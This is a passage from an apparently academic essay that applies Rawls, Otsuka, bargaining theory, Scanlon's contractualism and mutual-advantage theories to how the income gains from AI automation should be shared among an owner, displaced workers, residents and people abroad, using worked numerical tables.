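Rawls considers the strongest rival to the difference principle to be restricted utility, which maximises average welfare while setting a minimum below which no one may fall. He objects that it would require the less advantaged to accept less throughout their lives so that people who are already better off can gain more. He considers this a much heavier demand than any the difference principle places on the rich.

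A graph showing only the owner and the people abroad hides an important conflict in the example. On that graph, only the owner gains from moving past D. But moving from global to national priority also raises each displaced worker from 60 to 90, so people whose jobs AI has taken also want to enter the conflict segment.

### Otsuka's objection

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), a draft for a colloquium at New York University, accepts equal division as a baseline but denies that it leads to D. In the example, all the residents do better under national priority, compensation, and even the market than under equal shares. Under the market, the displaced workers have 30 instead of 15. If reciprocity means that everyone gains compared with equality, all three arrangements satisfy it.

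Rawls singles out D because it is the first efficient point reached by moving along the curve from equality. Otsuka sees no reason to consider the points in that order. The points represent different tax rates, and a society can choose any of them without passing through the others. If the residents compare compensation directly with equal shares, they find that everyone gains. If they then treat compensation as the new baseline, the owner loses 860 in a move to national priority.

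Rawls could instead rely on his remark that D is the efficient point nearest to equality, which does not depend on the order in which we move between points. But this reply assumes that closeness to equality still matters once everyone has gained by leaving it, and supporters of restricted utility deny this.

Otsuka adds that the veil of ignorance seems to favour restricted utility. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 20 residents would get 125 on average under national priority and 140 under compensation. With a floor of 40, which would rule out the market, she would have good reason to choose compensation. Rawls forbade people behind the veil to assume equal chances, but Otsuka thinks he had no adequate reason to do so.

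The objection is weaker when all 100 people count, because global priority is then the only option that leaves everyone better off than equal shares would. But this depends on the figures. If compensation gave people abroad 16 instead of 10, it would also leave everyone better off, and the equal baseline could no longer be used to choose between the two.

### What each person could have had

Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but on other grounds. He thinks Rawls's best argument is about heavy demands, because it compares one person's complaint with another's and does not depend on movement along the curve. But he thinks Rawls addresses it to the wrong party. For Rawls, "the least advantaged" are whoever has least under a given arrangement, and they may be different people under another. Otsuka replies that only particular people can gain or lose.

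His example is a country that can specialise either in information technology, which rewards mathematical skill, or in industry, which rewards manual skill. In both economies, the difference principle would give the worse-paid half $50,000 and the better-paid half $75,000. Restricted utility would give them $40,000 and $100,000. Mathematicians are the better-paid half in the technology economy, and mechanics are the better-paid half in the industrial one.

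A mechanic with an income of 50 in a technology economy under the difference principle could therefore have had 100 in an industrial economy under restricted utility. The difference principle has made him worse off, even though it makes the lowest income higher. To justify the principle to him, we have to look at what would happen to someone else under the alternative he prefers.

Otsuka compares the complaints of the mechanic and a mathematician whose income is 40 in three respects. The mechanic has lost more compared with what he could have had, 50 against the mathematician's 35. But the mathematician has the lower income, and he is 60 behind the better-paid group while the mechanic is only 25 behind. Otsuka judges that the lower income and wider gap outweigh the mechanic's larger loss, so the difference principle still holds. He accepts that the mechanic's complaint could be the stronger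 one if restricted utility cost the worst off very little and gave others a great deal. In his view, the difference principle follows from comparing complaints under favourable conditions and is not a basic principle of justice.

Governments could face a choice like the one in this example. AI that replaces office work and robots that replace manual work would leave different people worst off, and governments can influence which comes first through research funding and regulation. A translator who loses her income could reasonably ask why her country backed the technology that replaced her and not the one that would have replaced plumbers. It would not be enough to tell her that the worst-off group would have received the same income either way, whoever belonged to it.

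In the economy of 100 people, by contrast, each group contains the same people under every arrangement. A person abroad who gets 10 under national priority could have had 19.5. A displaced worker who gets 60 under global priority could have had 90. Her loss is larger in money (30 against 9.5) but smaller as a fraction of what she could have had (a third against nearly half), and she still has about three times as much as he would have under the arrangement he prefers. Otsuka's method identifies which of these facts are relevant to their complaints but doesn't give the facts exact weights.

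The method gives less guidance about distant generations. Otsuka points out that after about 80 years almost everyone in the workforce would owe their existence to the principle their society had adopted, so hardly anyone could complain that a different principle would have made them better off. He accepts that this weakens the case for the difference principle. His earlier article, *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off than…* (Otsuka, 2018), partly addresses the problem by arguing that the goodness of a distribution also matters in itself, regardless of who occupies which position.

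### Threat advantage

Bargaining theorists start from a different baseline. They ask what self-interested people would agree to, given what each gets if the talks fail. Game theorists call that outcome the nonagreement point.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known solution, which is to multiply together everyone's gains over the nonagreement point and choose the agreement with the largest product. Suppose two people can divide 100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. An equal split gives the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. If one of them would have 40 even without a deal, the product is largest when she gets 70 and the other person gets 30, because each then gains 30. Her better fallback raises her share by 20, although she contributes nothing more.

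A party that loses less than the other if talks break down has a threat advantage, because it can use the threat of a breakdown to get better terms. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). In a 1954 lecture, he considered how Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, should divide their evenings of practice when each disturbs the other. Luke would rather have silence than both instruments at once, while Matthew would rather have the noise. Braithwaite used game theory to work out a fair division, which gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

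In *Justice as Fairness* (1958), Rawls objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. He added that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, and Luke were a violinist who played sonatas, the same analysis would let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that bargaining theory could describe how amoral egoists behave but could not explain what fairness is.

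In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) made the objection more general: "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." A principle of justice has to rank people's claims by relevant facts about them that do not depend on their social position or power to intimidate others. Trial by combat also produces a ranking, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force. In Rawls's view, bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point. The veil of ignorance provides one, because people who do not know their bargaining strength cannot use it.

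Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes reply that if morality is supposed to benefit everyone, it has to benefit the strong too, and they will compare any agreement with what they could get without it. Terms that ignore their strength may be fair but give them no self-interested reason to comply. Rawls relied on people's sense of justice to make them comply, so the dispute depends partly on how far people will act against their own interests because they think the terms are fair.

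Gauthier tried to find a position between these two. His bargainers know their talents and possessions and can threaten to refuse cooperation, but they may not start with gains that violate his proviso, such as those taken by force. A more recent proposal, *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* (Studtmann, 2025), uses a moral rule to choose the nonagreement points and treats them as rights, which makes bargaining power equal before anyone bargains. This meets Rawls's objection by conceding part of it, since a moral rule, rather than the bargaining itself, makes the starting point fair.

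The fairness of the terms also depends on how people treat one another when they bargain. Otsuka's article on fair cooperation describes surfers who had the same opportunities as everyone else and chose not to work. When they grow hungry, employers offer them sweatshop jobs. The starting point was equal and both sides gain, but the employers still exploit the surfers' need. Conversely, a rich carpenter with a boat and a poor weaver with a sail may sell them together for more than the two would fetch separately. If they share the extra money in proportion to the separate prices, Otsuka thinks the deal can be fair even though their initial wealth was unfairly distributed.

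### Nash and Gauthier applied to the example

Gauthier's solution is called minimax relative concession. Each person first claims the most they could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the baseline. A person's relative concession is the part of the hoped-for gain that they give up:

(claim − outcome) ÷ (claim − baseline).

A person's relative concession is 0 if they get everything they claimed and 1 if they gain nothing. The bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, Braybrooke (2010) notes a mirror-image principle based on the part of the gain each person keeps.

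Suppose each of the four groups sends one representative and the baseline is no advanced AI. The owner claims 1,650, the displaced workers and the other residents 90, and the people abroad 19.5. The owner cannot claim 2,000, because the market leaves others below the baseline.

| | Owner's concession | Displaced workers' | Other residents' | People abroad's | Largest | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
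| Compensation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| National priority | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Global priority | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.87 | 190,000 |

Both solutions select global priority because it is the only arrangement in which every group gains something, not because either solution favours the poor. Under the other two arrangements, at least one group gains nothing, which makes the Nash product 0 and the largest concession 1.

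The result therefore depends heavily on which arrangements are on the list. Nash and Gauthier both allow people to agree on a lottery. If the four representatives judge lotteries by average income, a coin toss between national and global priority does better on both measures, with a product of about 1.3 million and a largest concession of 0.71. The result also depends on who takes part. If only the residents bargain, national priority wins, with a largest concession of 0.55.

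Changing the baseline has an even greater effect. If the market continues when talks fail, neither solution can depart from the market outcome, because every alternative leaves the owner worse off. The owner can also block alternatives with a smaller threat. Suppose he could move his machines to another country and keep 800 while everyone else went back to their incomes without AI. National priority would give him 790 and global priority 300, so he would refuse both. Only compensation would still improve on a breakdown without making anyone worse off.

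Bargaining theorists have not agreed on a single best solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that under Nash's solution, a person can end up with less after new outcomes become possible, even if all of those outcomes are better for her. Gauthier's later version, maximin proportionate gain, avoids this problem, but unlike Nash's solution, it may give some members of a group reason to renegotiate among themselves the division of what they received. Since AI would greatly expand what is possible, a solution that can leave someone worse off when options improve seems a poor choice for dividing its gains.

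### If workers can no longer withhold their labour

As long as the owner needs the nine workers to run his machines, they can prevent the whole gain by refusing to work. If bargaining fails, everyone returns to their income without advanced AI, so bargaining starts from those incomes. Once the machines can run without the workers, the market outcome applies if bargaining fails. The workers then lose 20 of their 50 and can no longer bargain for more. In a theory that accepts whatever nonagreement point exists, replacing the workers makes the market outcome stable.

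The veil of ignorance keeps Rawls's principles from changing in this way, but he did assume some equality of power. *Justice as Fairness* supposes that no one is normally strong enough to dominate the others, and *A Theory of Justice* lists this among the conditions that make justice possible and necessary. Rawls took this account largely from David Hume, who thought people would owe kindness, but not justice, to creatures too weak to resist them. If displaced workers could no longer obstruct anyone's plans, a follower of Hume might conclude that they had no claims of justice on the owner.

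This conclusion does not follow from what Rawls wrote. His condition concerns people's physical and mental powers, and the owner is no stronger or cleverer than the workers. The owner is powerful because the law gives him control of the machines. Principles of justice are supposed to assess property law, so the power he holds under existing rules cannot exempt those rules from criticism. The argument would be weaker if the machines could enforce his control without police, courts or voters, because his power would then no longer depend on anyone else's cooperation.

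Rawls also says that anyone's plans can be blocked by "the united force of others". Displaced workers still have votes after they lose the power to strike, and in a country of 20 people the owner has only one vote. People abroad have no vote there and never had the power to strike, so automation could leave residents in the position foreigners are already in.

The timing and enforcement of an agreement both matter. Suppose the workers help introduce AI in return for a promised share of the income. Once the machines run by themselves, the owner already has what he bargained for. He is then like Hobbes's "Foole", who asks why he should keep a promise after the other party has done its part.

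Gauthier answered that people do better in the long run if they are disposed to keep fair agreements, because others will cooperate only with those they can trust. An owner who no longer needs the workers' cooperation therefore has less reason to keep his word. Rawls, too, expected the more advantaged to be most likely to seek new terms, since they hold more positions of authority and stand to gain from moving into the conflict segment. Workers who receive shares in the machines before losing their jobs would not have to rely on the owner's promise, but they would still need courts willing to protect their property.

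## How competing objections are weighed

Whether a division of the gains from AI passes Scanlon's test depends on how strong each person's reasons are compared with everyone else's. What people could do to each other if talks broke down does not affect the result.

### The procedure step by step

The first step is to take a principle and work out what positions people would occupy if everyone followed it. Suppose the principle is that owners may keep everything their machines earn. In the economy of 100 people, this principle produces the market, and the positions are the owner, a displaced worker, another resident and a person abroad.

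The next step is to state the reasons someone in each position would have for objecting. Scanlon allows only "generic reasons", meaning reasons people commonly have because of their position. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* gives poverty, ill health, physical harm and the loss of free choice as examples, and excludes personal tastes. A displaced worker can therefore object that an income of 30 makes it hard to keep her home, but not that she was fond of her old office.

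We then compare the strongest objection any one person has to the principle with the strongest objection any one person has to an alternative. Between the market and compensation, the owner stands to lose more money (350 against 20), but a displaced worker stands to lose more of what anyone needs. If her objection is stronger than anyone's objection to compensation, she can reasonably reject the market. People who would do better under other arrangements can still object to compensation, so rejecting the market does not automatically justify it.

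In his 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, Scanlon explained why this procedure does not always favour the worst-off person. The person who does worst under a principle is the most likely to have a good objection to it, but doing worst does not guarantee one. Her objection is strong when her position is very bad in absolute terms and an alternative would make it much better. It weakens as her position improves, or as her possible gain shrinks compared with what others would have to give up. Rawls's difference principle, applied without limits, would let a gain of one dollar for the worst-off group outweigh any loss to people above it. Scanlon thought Rawls meant it only for major inequalities created by a society's basic institutions, and ownership of AI could create such inequalities.

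People object to general principles rather than single acts, so small losses to the same person can be added together. Scanlon (2025) points out in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* that effects too small to matter individually can become a serious burden within one life. If 20 AI products each take 2% of the income a translator has left, none does her much harm, but together they take a third of her income. She can object to the whole loss because all of it falls on her.

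### Objections that are not about income

Some objections concern a person's standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* imagines a lawn that survives as long as 90% of people keep off it. If a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else can object that it treats race as a reason to favour some people over others. They can object even if the only alternative is to keep everybody off, which would still leave them unable to use the lawn. Similarly, a displaced worker could object to an AI dividend that only displaced workers had to prove their good character to receive, even if every applicant got the money.

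Other objections concern work. Under national priority, displaced workers receive 90, well above the 50 they used to earn, but they may lose the chance to use their skills and be useful to other people. These are generic reasons to object, because people in very different occupations share them. Their strength depends on what else the workers could do with their time and on how much keeping the jobs would burden others. A patient waiting for a treatment that automated laboratories would find sooner has a much stronger objection to reserving laboratory work for humans than the workers have to automating it.

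Control matters too, partly because of what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. People have reason to want certain things not to happen to them, and also to be justifiably confident that they won't. A worker who receives 90 as a gift that the owner can stop therefore has an objection even in years when the money arrives. She would not have that objection if the 90 came from shares she owned.

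The owner can also appeal to security. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but add many more to White's. Scanlon replies that a rule requiring such transfers whenever the recipient would gain more would also require White to give up the organ as soon as somebody else needed it more. He concludes that White does not have sufficient reason to insist on the rule.

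An owner could say the same about a rule that let others claim any income they needed more than he did, since nobody could then plan around what they had. But this is a better argument for stable taxes, announced in advance, than for low ones. Scanlon's answer also relies on each person being both a possible giver and a possible receiver. That is true of organs, which anyone might need, but hardly any of the people abroad will ever own the machines and so be in a position to give.

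### How the measure decides the verdict

To compare objections about income, we need some way to measure them. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* examines a formal version of Scanlon's procedure known as the Complaint Model. In this model, a person's objection to a distribution is larger the worse off she is under it and the more she loses compared with the distribution that is best for her. Voorhoeve combines these two factors by converting each level of well-being into a "moral value" that rises more slowly as well-being increases. The size of her objection is the moral value she loses.

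In one example, a council can either remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the ocean, raising her well-being from 49 to 79, or improve a park for Bob, raising his from 48 to 52. If moral value is the square root of well-being, Ann's objection to losing out has a strength of 1.9 and Bob's has a strength of 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If the park would instead raise Bob's well-being from 0 to 4, the same four-unit gain would give his objection a strength of 2, and the council should improve the park.

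The choice between national and global priority depends heavily on the formula. This table gives the change for one person in each position, in thousands of dollars a year and on two other scales.

| | Income under national → global priority | Change in dollars | Change in logarithm of income | Size of change in 1/income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 790 → 300 | −490 | −0.97 | 0.002 |
| Displaced worker or other resident | 90 → 60 | −30 | −0.41 | 0.006 |
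| Person abroad | 10 → 19.5 | +9.5 | +0.67 | 0.049 |

In dollars, the owner has by far the largest objection. A logarithmic scale treats equal percentage changes as equally serious, so an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. The owner still has the largest objection here, because he loses 62% of his income. On the 1/income scale, an extra dollar matters only a quarter as much to someone with twice the income. A person abroad then has an objection to national priority that is nearly nine times as large as anyone's objection to global priority.

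The owner's objection is also stronger if we apply Voorhoeve's square root directly to income, because his loss comes to 10.8 and the gain for a person abroad comes to 1.3. The richest person's objection can therefore prevail even under a formula that gives priority to the worse off, because his income changes by so much more than theirs.

We can test each scale by asking what loss to a poor person it treats as equal to the owner's. On the logarithmic scale, the owner's fall from 790 to 300 is as serious as a person abroad falling from 10 to 3.8. This is very hard to accept, because the owner would still have five times as much as any other resident, while the person abroad could go hungry. On the 1/income scale, his loss is as serious as a person abroad falling from 10 to 9.8, or losing about $200 a year. This is much closer to the reasons that people in these positions actually have, though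 some people will think it counts his loss too lightly.

No formula can replace judgement in weighing objections. Scanlon stresses that an amount of money or pain is different from the strength of a reason, and that moving from one to the other is a substantive step. He also does not claim that the answers will always be clear.

### Many small gains against a few large losses

Suppose a new AI service saves 300 million users $100 each and costs 100,000 workers $40,000 each. The users gain $30 billion in total and the workers lose $4 billion, so introducing the service is better on a sum of gains and losses. But each worker loses 400 times as much if the service is introduced as any user does if it is not, so the workers have the strongest individual objections.

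In his original theory, Scanlon ruled out aggregation, which means adding up different people's small gains or losses to outweigh one person's large one. In his best-known example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final, and rescuing him would interrupt the match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought we must rescue Jones, because each viewer would lose only a few minutes of enjoyment and no one would suffer the combined loss.

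Contractualists have two replies to the objection that the ban would forbid most new technology, since machines have often destroyed a few people's livelihoods while making goods slightly cheaper for everyone else. First, a general rule against such machines would leave each person worse off by much more than $100, because she would lose the benefit of every invention it blocked, and one person's losses can be added together. Second, the realistic alternative to leaving workers with the loss is usually to compensate them. Each user could pay about $13 to cover the workers' entire loss and still be $87 better off. The workers can therefore reject a principle that lets companies introduce the service without compensating them, because the strongest objection to compensation is that each user would pay $13.

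The ban causes more trouble when no such payment is possible. In a case from John Taurek, the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each of the six has the same objection to being left to die. If numbers do not count, the lifeguard might as well toss a coin, but most people think she should save the five. Scanlon first answered that numbers could break ties, because otherwise each extra swimmer could complain that her presence made no difference. Michael Otsuka replied that this complaint gives no single swimmer a strong enough reason of her own.

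Scanlon now accepts the criticism and calls his ban a mistake. He had compared each person's objection with only the strongest one on the other side, which does not take everyone's reasons into account. In his new version, the lone swimmer must consider all five people who would die if the lifeguard saved him. One of their reasons balances his and the other four remain, so he cannot reasonably insist on being saved. Still, only an individual can reject a principle. Many small reasons can make it unreasonable for someone else to object, but they can't combine into an objection that no individual has.

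This works well when everyone faces the same loss. For unequal losses, *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. We add up the claims on each side, but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. Saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can therefore outweigh saving one person's life, but preventing very minor harms cannot, however many people would suffer them.

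Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is a malaria charity) reaches a similar conclusion by adding people to a case one at a time. If someone can save either Nora's life or one other person from paraplegia, they should save Nora. If a second person also faces paraplegia, that ought to make some difference, perhaps by replacing Nora's certain rescue with a lottery weighted heavily in her favour. As more people face paraplegia, it eventually becomes wrong not to save them instead of Nora. Adding people who face only paper cuts makes no difference, because a paper cut is irrelevant next to a death.

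If a claim is relevant only when it is at least a fifth as large as the strongest competing claim, the users' $100 savings do not count against the workers' $40,000 losses. But a medical AI that displaced the same workers might save other people's lives, and those people would have relevant claims, perhaps stronger than the workers'.

Any such threshold can produce a cycle. Compare one person who would lose $40,000, 100 people who would lose $10,000 each, and 10,000 people who would lose $2,500 each. With a threshold of a fifth, the 100 defeat the one and the 10,000 defeat the 100, but the one defeats the 10,000 because their claims are too small to count against hers. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems that such cycles cause for his principle.

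Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, objects to the ban on combining different people's claims. He thinks utilitarians go wrong by ignoring who gets the benefits, not by adding them up. Suppose Jack and a million others will all die at 30 without treatment. Doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack has the largest individual claim, but Parfit thinks it would clearly be wrong to give him all 40 extra years. He would let the others appeal to their combined benefit, and would give people stronger claims the worse off they are.

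His argument implies that the ban, though it seems to protect the weak, can protect the owner in the choice between national and global priority for sharing AI's gains. On the logarithmic scale, the owner's objection of 0.97 outweighs the claim of each of the 80 people abroad, which is only 0.67. But their claims are easily large enough to be relevant to his. Once we add them up, they total 53, against about 9 for all 20 residents, so global priority wins even without the steeper 1/income scale.

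### The principles compared group by group

The next table shows each group's strongest income objection to each arrangement. It compares a group member's income under that arrangement with the most she could have had under any of the others.

| Arrangement | Owner | Displaced workers | Other residents | People abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | None | 30, not 90 | 70, not 90 | 9, not 19.5 |
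| Compensation | 1,650, not 2,000 | 50, not 90 | 70, not 90 | 10, not 19.5 |
| National priority | 790, not 2,000 | None | None | 10, not 19.5 |
| Global priority | 300, not 2,000 | 60, not 90 | 60, not 90 | None |
| Equal shares | 15, not 2,000 | 15, not 90 | 15, not 90 | 15, not 19.5 |

If we still compare one person with one person, each scale selects the arrangement whose largest objection is smallest.

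| Arrangement | Largest objection in dollars (thousands) | By logarithm | By 1/income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | **60** (displaced workers) | 1.10 (displaced workers) | 0.060 (people abroad) |
| Compensation | 350 (owner) | **0.67** (people abroad) | 0.049 (people abroad) |
| National priority | 1,210 (owner) | 0.93 (owner) | 0.049 (people abroad) |
| Global priority | 1,700 (owner) | 1.90 (owner) | **0.006** (workers and other residents) |
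| Equal shares | 1,985 (owner) | 4.89 (owner) | 0.066 (owner) |

Choosing the arrangement with the greatest total, which is the market, is defensible only if we compare objections in dollars or give just slightly more weight to a dollar for people who have less. The displaced workers can object that they lose their jobs and two-fifths of their income while the country becomes far richer. The owner may reply that large rewards are a necessary incentive, but the totals for the other arrangements already account for the output that would be lost through redistribution.

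Suppose society chooses the arrangement with the greatest total among those that keep all 100 people at or above a floor. With a floor of 10, that arrangement is compensation. With any floor above 10 and up to 19.5, it is global priority. Most of the dispute about a floor is therefore about its level. A person abroad who is exactly at a floor of 10 can object that she has no further claim however rich the owner becomes, and the owner can object to any floor that leaves him 1,350 worse off than compensation would.

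Compensation comes out best when objections are weighed by the logarithm of income. Its weakness is that it requires only that no one be left poorer. Displaced workers get back their old pay but not their work, and people abroad gain nothing, though their income could nearly double.

If everyone counts, the difference principle selects global priority, which also wins on the 1/income scale. National priority doesn't win on any of the three scales unless people abroad are left out. If only residents count, national priority wins on the 1/income scale, but compensation still wins on the logarithmic scale.

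Equal shares fails on every scale, because global priority gives everyone more. Its defenders could still object that the owner's 300 might give him power over people with 60 or 19.5. But a society could limit that power directly, through voting rights or rules about who controls the machines, and this would face much weaker objections than making everyone poorer.

These verdicts depend on which arrangements we include. Suppose we add one that pays each displaced worker 150, leaves the owner with 100 and gives nobody else more than they could already have had. The owner would have a huge objection to it, and it would not win. But it would raise the workers' objection to compensation from 0.59 to 1.10, as measured by the logarithm, so national priority would defeat compensation. Voorhoeve considers this kind of effect inconvenient but not irrational, because what people could have had is supposed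 to matter.

His stronger criticism involves 900 patients spread around an island, all with a disease that worsens by the same amount each day. If the doctors take one road, they treat one patient a day on days 1 to 900. If they take another, they treat the last patient on day 2 and everyone else two days later than on the first road, so the treatments fall on days 2 to 901. The last patient would wait 898 days longer under the first plan, while no one would wait more than two days longer under the second. Under the Complaint Model, the doctors should therefore choose the second plan, even though whoever is worst off, second worst off and so on would be treated a day earlier under the first. Voorhoeve concludes that we should reject the model. His objection matters most for AI policies that change who ends up in which position, such as whether office work or manual work disappears first.

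Another worry is that no arrangement would be acceptable to every group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel argues that any principle of aid may ask too much of the rich or offer too little to the very poor, judged from each group's own point of view. If each group may judge this way, the owner can reject global priority and people abroad can reject every other arrangement. Scanlon's procedure avoids this deadlock because a person must withdraw even a serious objection if every alternative would give someone else a stronger one.

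More than one arrangement might be acceptable. Adams (2001) suggests that there could be several sets of principles that no one could reasonably reject, and some kinds of action that all of them forbid. If reasonable people can disagree about whether the logarithm or 1/income better reflects the strength of objections, compensation and global priority may both be defensible. The market and equal shares would still fail, because each does worse than compensation on both scales.

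### Whether "reasonable" assumes the conclusion

Critics say that the procedure is circular. If a person may reject a principle because it permits wrong or unfair acts, we have to know what is wrong or unfair before we can apply the test. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" and "it is unfair" do not count as reasons at this stage. A displaced worker has to say how the market affects her, for example that it leaves her with 30 when she could have had 50. Likewise, the owner cannot simply claim a right to all the income from his machines.

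Scanlon also denies that "reasonable" is itself a moral word. He takes it to mean having sufficient reason, given a certain range of considerations, just as a belief can be reasonable given the evidence. He agrees that counting the personal reasons of everyone affected, and treating similar reasons as equally important, is in a broad sense a moral decision. He defends this decision on the grounds that people have good reason to want to live with others on such terms, rather than by appealing to rights that the theory was meant to explain.

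Scanlon is less confident about relevance. Whether users' $100 savings should count at all against a worker's livelihood depends on what we owe to each of them, which is a moral question. Contractualism can sometimes answer it by appeal to promises and other relations between people, but he accepts that it may not always be able to, and that the theory explains less as a result.

The choice of scale can be circular in the same way. Someone who adopts the 1/income scale because it selects global priority has assumed what she wanted to prove. She can avoid this by first testing the scale on cases unrelated to AI, such as dividing flood relief between a person who lost a second home and a person who lost her only home. If people accept the scale there, they need a reason to reject it when the money comes from AI.

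Critics make the related charge that the test is redundant, because if poverty gives the worker a reason to reject the market, then poverty already explains why the market is wrong. Suikkanen reports the reply that we still need the theory to get from several people's objections to a conclusion about what to do. The reply is a good one for AI, because every arrangement in the example leaves someone with less than she could have had, so a loss alone doesn't show which arrangement is wrong.

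## Claims from contribution when human work is no longer needed

Comparing people's objections assumes that each person is entitled to object. A long tradition bases that entitlement on work. On this view, fair terms hold among people who produce things together, and each person can claim a share because the others need her work. If a machine can do that work, the others no longer need her to do it, and she seems to lose her claim along with her job.

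How far her work could lose its value is partly an economic question. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that AI able to do every human task will push wages to zero. His equations do not show this. In his first model the wage is

w = βA(K + K_AGI)^α L^(β−1),

where L is human labour, K and K_AGI are ordinary capital and AI capital, A is productivity, and α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and labour. Stiefenhofer takes β to be below 1, so the exponent on L is negative, and the wage rises as firms employ fewer people. His conclusion needs the further assumption that a machine can replace a person task for task. If a machine does an hour of her work for $1, no employer has a reason to pay her more than $1.

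### Justice as mutual advantage

Gauthier's theory is a modern example of justice as mutual advantage, which holds that just rules are the ones self-interested people would accept because each gains when everyone follows them. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) examines the standard criticism of this view, the Vulnerability Objection. If only those who add to the surplus from cooperation can claim part of it, people too ill or disabled to add anything have no claim. Eriksson counts people as vulnerable if they contribute less than they need to survive. Someone who works hard but can earn only $1 an hour when she needs $5 is vulnerable in this sense.

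*As deficiências e o contrato social* (Nussbaum, 2010) quotes Gauthier's remark that the problem is care for disabled people whose needs cost more than anything they could produce, not care for the elderly, who paid for it with their earlier work. By this reasoning, a translator who loses her income at 60 has already paid for her support, but her daughter, who never found a first job, has not.

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tried to defend the theory by arguing that the objection wrongly assumes that only contributors may benefit. His later book *Strategic Justice* supports this with a repeated game. In each round, chance makes some people providers, who produce a good and decide how much of it to share with a partner. Active partners can destroy the good if they dislike the offer, while inactive partners can do nothing. Everyone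 is inactive some of the time, so everyone does better if providers always give away half. Players enforce the rule by refusing to share with anyone who has broken it.

Eriksson accepts the result but denies that it answers the objection. The players share with inactive people because they expect to be inactive themselves. If they can identify the people who will never be providers, they do even better by sharing only with everyone else. Vanderschraaf could drop the requirement to contribute for anyone unable to meet it, but Eriksson replies that this adds a moral assumption to a theory that was supposed to rest on self-interest.

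Full automation would be a harder case for Vanderschraaf's model than the one in Eriksson's critique. An owner whose machines keep working while he is ill never becomes an inactive recipient, so he does not need the insurance that sharing provides. Displaced workers also cannot destroy the good being shared by refusing to take part. The model therefore gives people a self-interested reason to agree on sharing only before they know whose work AI will replace.

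Some writers count obeying the law as a contribution. Eriksson points out that self-interested people would pay for obedience only in proportion to the damage someone could do by disobeying. Displaced workers who could riot would then get more than people too frail to leave home, which is close to the threat advantage that Rawls refused to count as justice. On this theory, the owner should likewise fund retraining only if the new skills are worth more to him than they cost.

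A defender can also accept the exclusion and deny that it is so terrible. The economist Robert Sugden defends Hume's account of justice in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2021). Eriksson reports that Sugden thinks we have duties to help vulnerable people, but that these are not duties of justice. Such duties could keep a displaced worker fed, but they would not give her grounds to challenge a division that leaves her with 30 and the owner with 2,000. Even where mutual advantage does protect vulnerable people, critics can object that the protection is a matter of luck. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates this objection from the claim that such protection is impossible.

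### Reciprocity without equal usefulness

Brian Barry rejected justice as mutual advantage mainly because strong people can often do better by dominating weak people than by cooperating with them. A rule that everyone must gain from cooperation then permits very unjust terms. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) describes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that Barry had overlooked a position between egoism and strict impartiality. People can be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well, even when breaking the commitment would benefit them. Gibbard attributed this position to Rawls, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that Rawls placed reciprocity between altruistic impartiality and mutual advantage.

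Barry objected that returning like for like, however sincerely, still seems to leave out anyone who has nothing to give. Rawls's own theory made this objection hard to dismiss, because he assumed that all members of society would be "fully cooperating" throughout their adult lives, and he left severe, permanent disability for legislators to deal with later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that people behind the veil of ignorance who know they do not represent anyone with such a disability have no self-interested reason to provide for it, and have a reason not to, since the people they do represent would pay. Assuming that everyone cooperates fully would also stop them from planning for an economy that needs few workers.

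Philosophers sympathetic to Rawls have proposed several repairs. Cynthia Stark would drop the assumption when the parties write a constitution. Henry Richardson would drop it from the start, arguing that the veil of ignorance works without any premise about reciprocity. Martha Nussbaum replies that a theory without reciprocity or rough equality of powers is hardly a contract theory any more. Jonathan Quong keeps the contract for people who contribute and relies on a separate, enforceable duty to aid everyone else. Quong's solution would be a serious loss for displaced workers. They would go from being partners with a claim to a share to being recipients of aid, and the duty to aid them would end when their need did.

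Lister has a better answer, which distinguishes people who can't contribute from people who won't. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who refuses to do her part when she could fails to recognise others as equals, but someone who is unable to do it shows them no disrespect. Lister therefore makes duties of distributive justice depend on a reasonable assurance that others will reciprocate *if they are able*. Basic duties, such as the duty not to torture people and the duty to save someone from starvation when this takes little sacrifice, do not depend on that assurance.

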